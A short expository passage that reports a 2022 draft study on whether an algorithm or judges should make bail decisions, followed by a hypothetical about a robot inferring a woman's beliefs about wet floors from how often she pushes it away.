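That possibility affects what a court should do about the mistakes. In the 2022 draft, letting an algorithm decide only for defendants with the highest or lowest predicted risk was never worse than letting these judges decide every case, and it raised the study's worst-case measure of social welfare by up to 20%. Letting the algorithm decide every case could lower that measure by up to 25%, depending on how one weighs jailing people against missed court dates.

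The robot in the corridor could use the first assumption. Suppose it knows that rain makes wet floors more common and has no effect on how the woman feels about robots. If she pushes it away on 60% of rainy days and 15% of dry ones, the extra pushes must come from what she believes about the floor. The robot could then check whether, among rainy days that look alike to its sensors, she pushes it away more often when the floor is wet. But if rain also keeps her at her desk over lunch, when she most wants to be left alone, the assumption fails, and the robot would mistake some of her dislike for beliefs about the floor.
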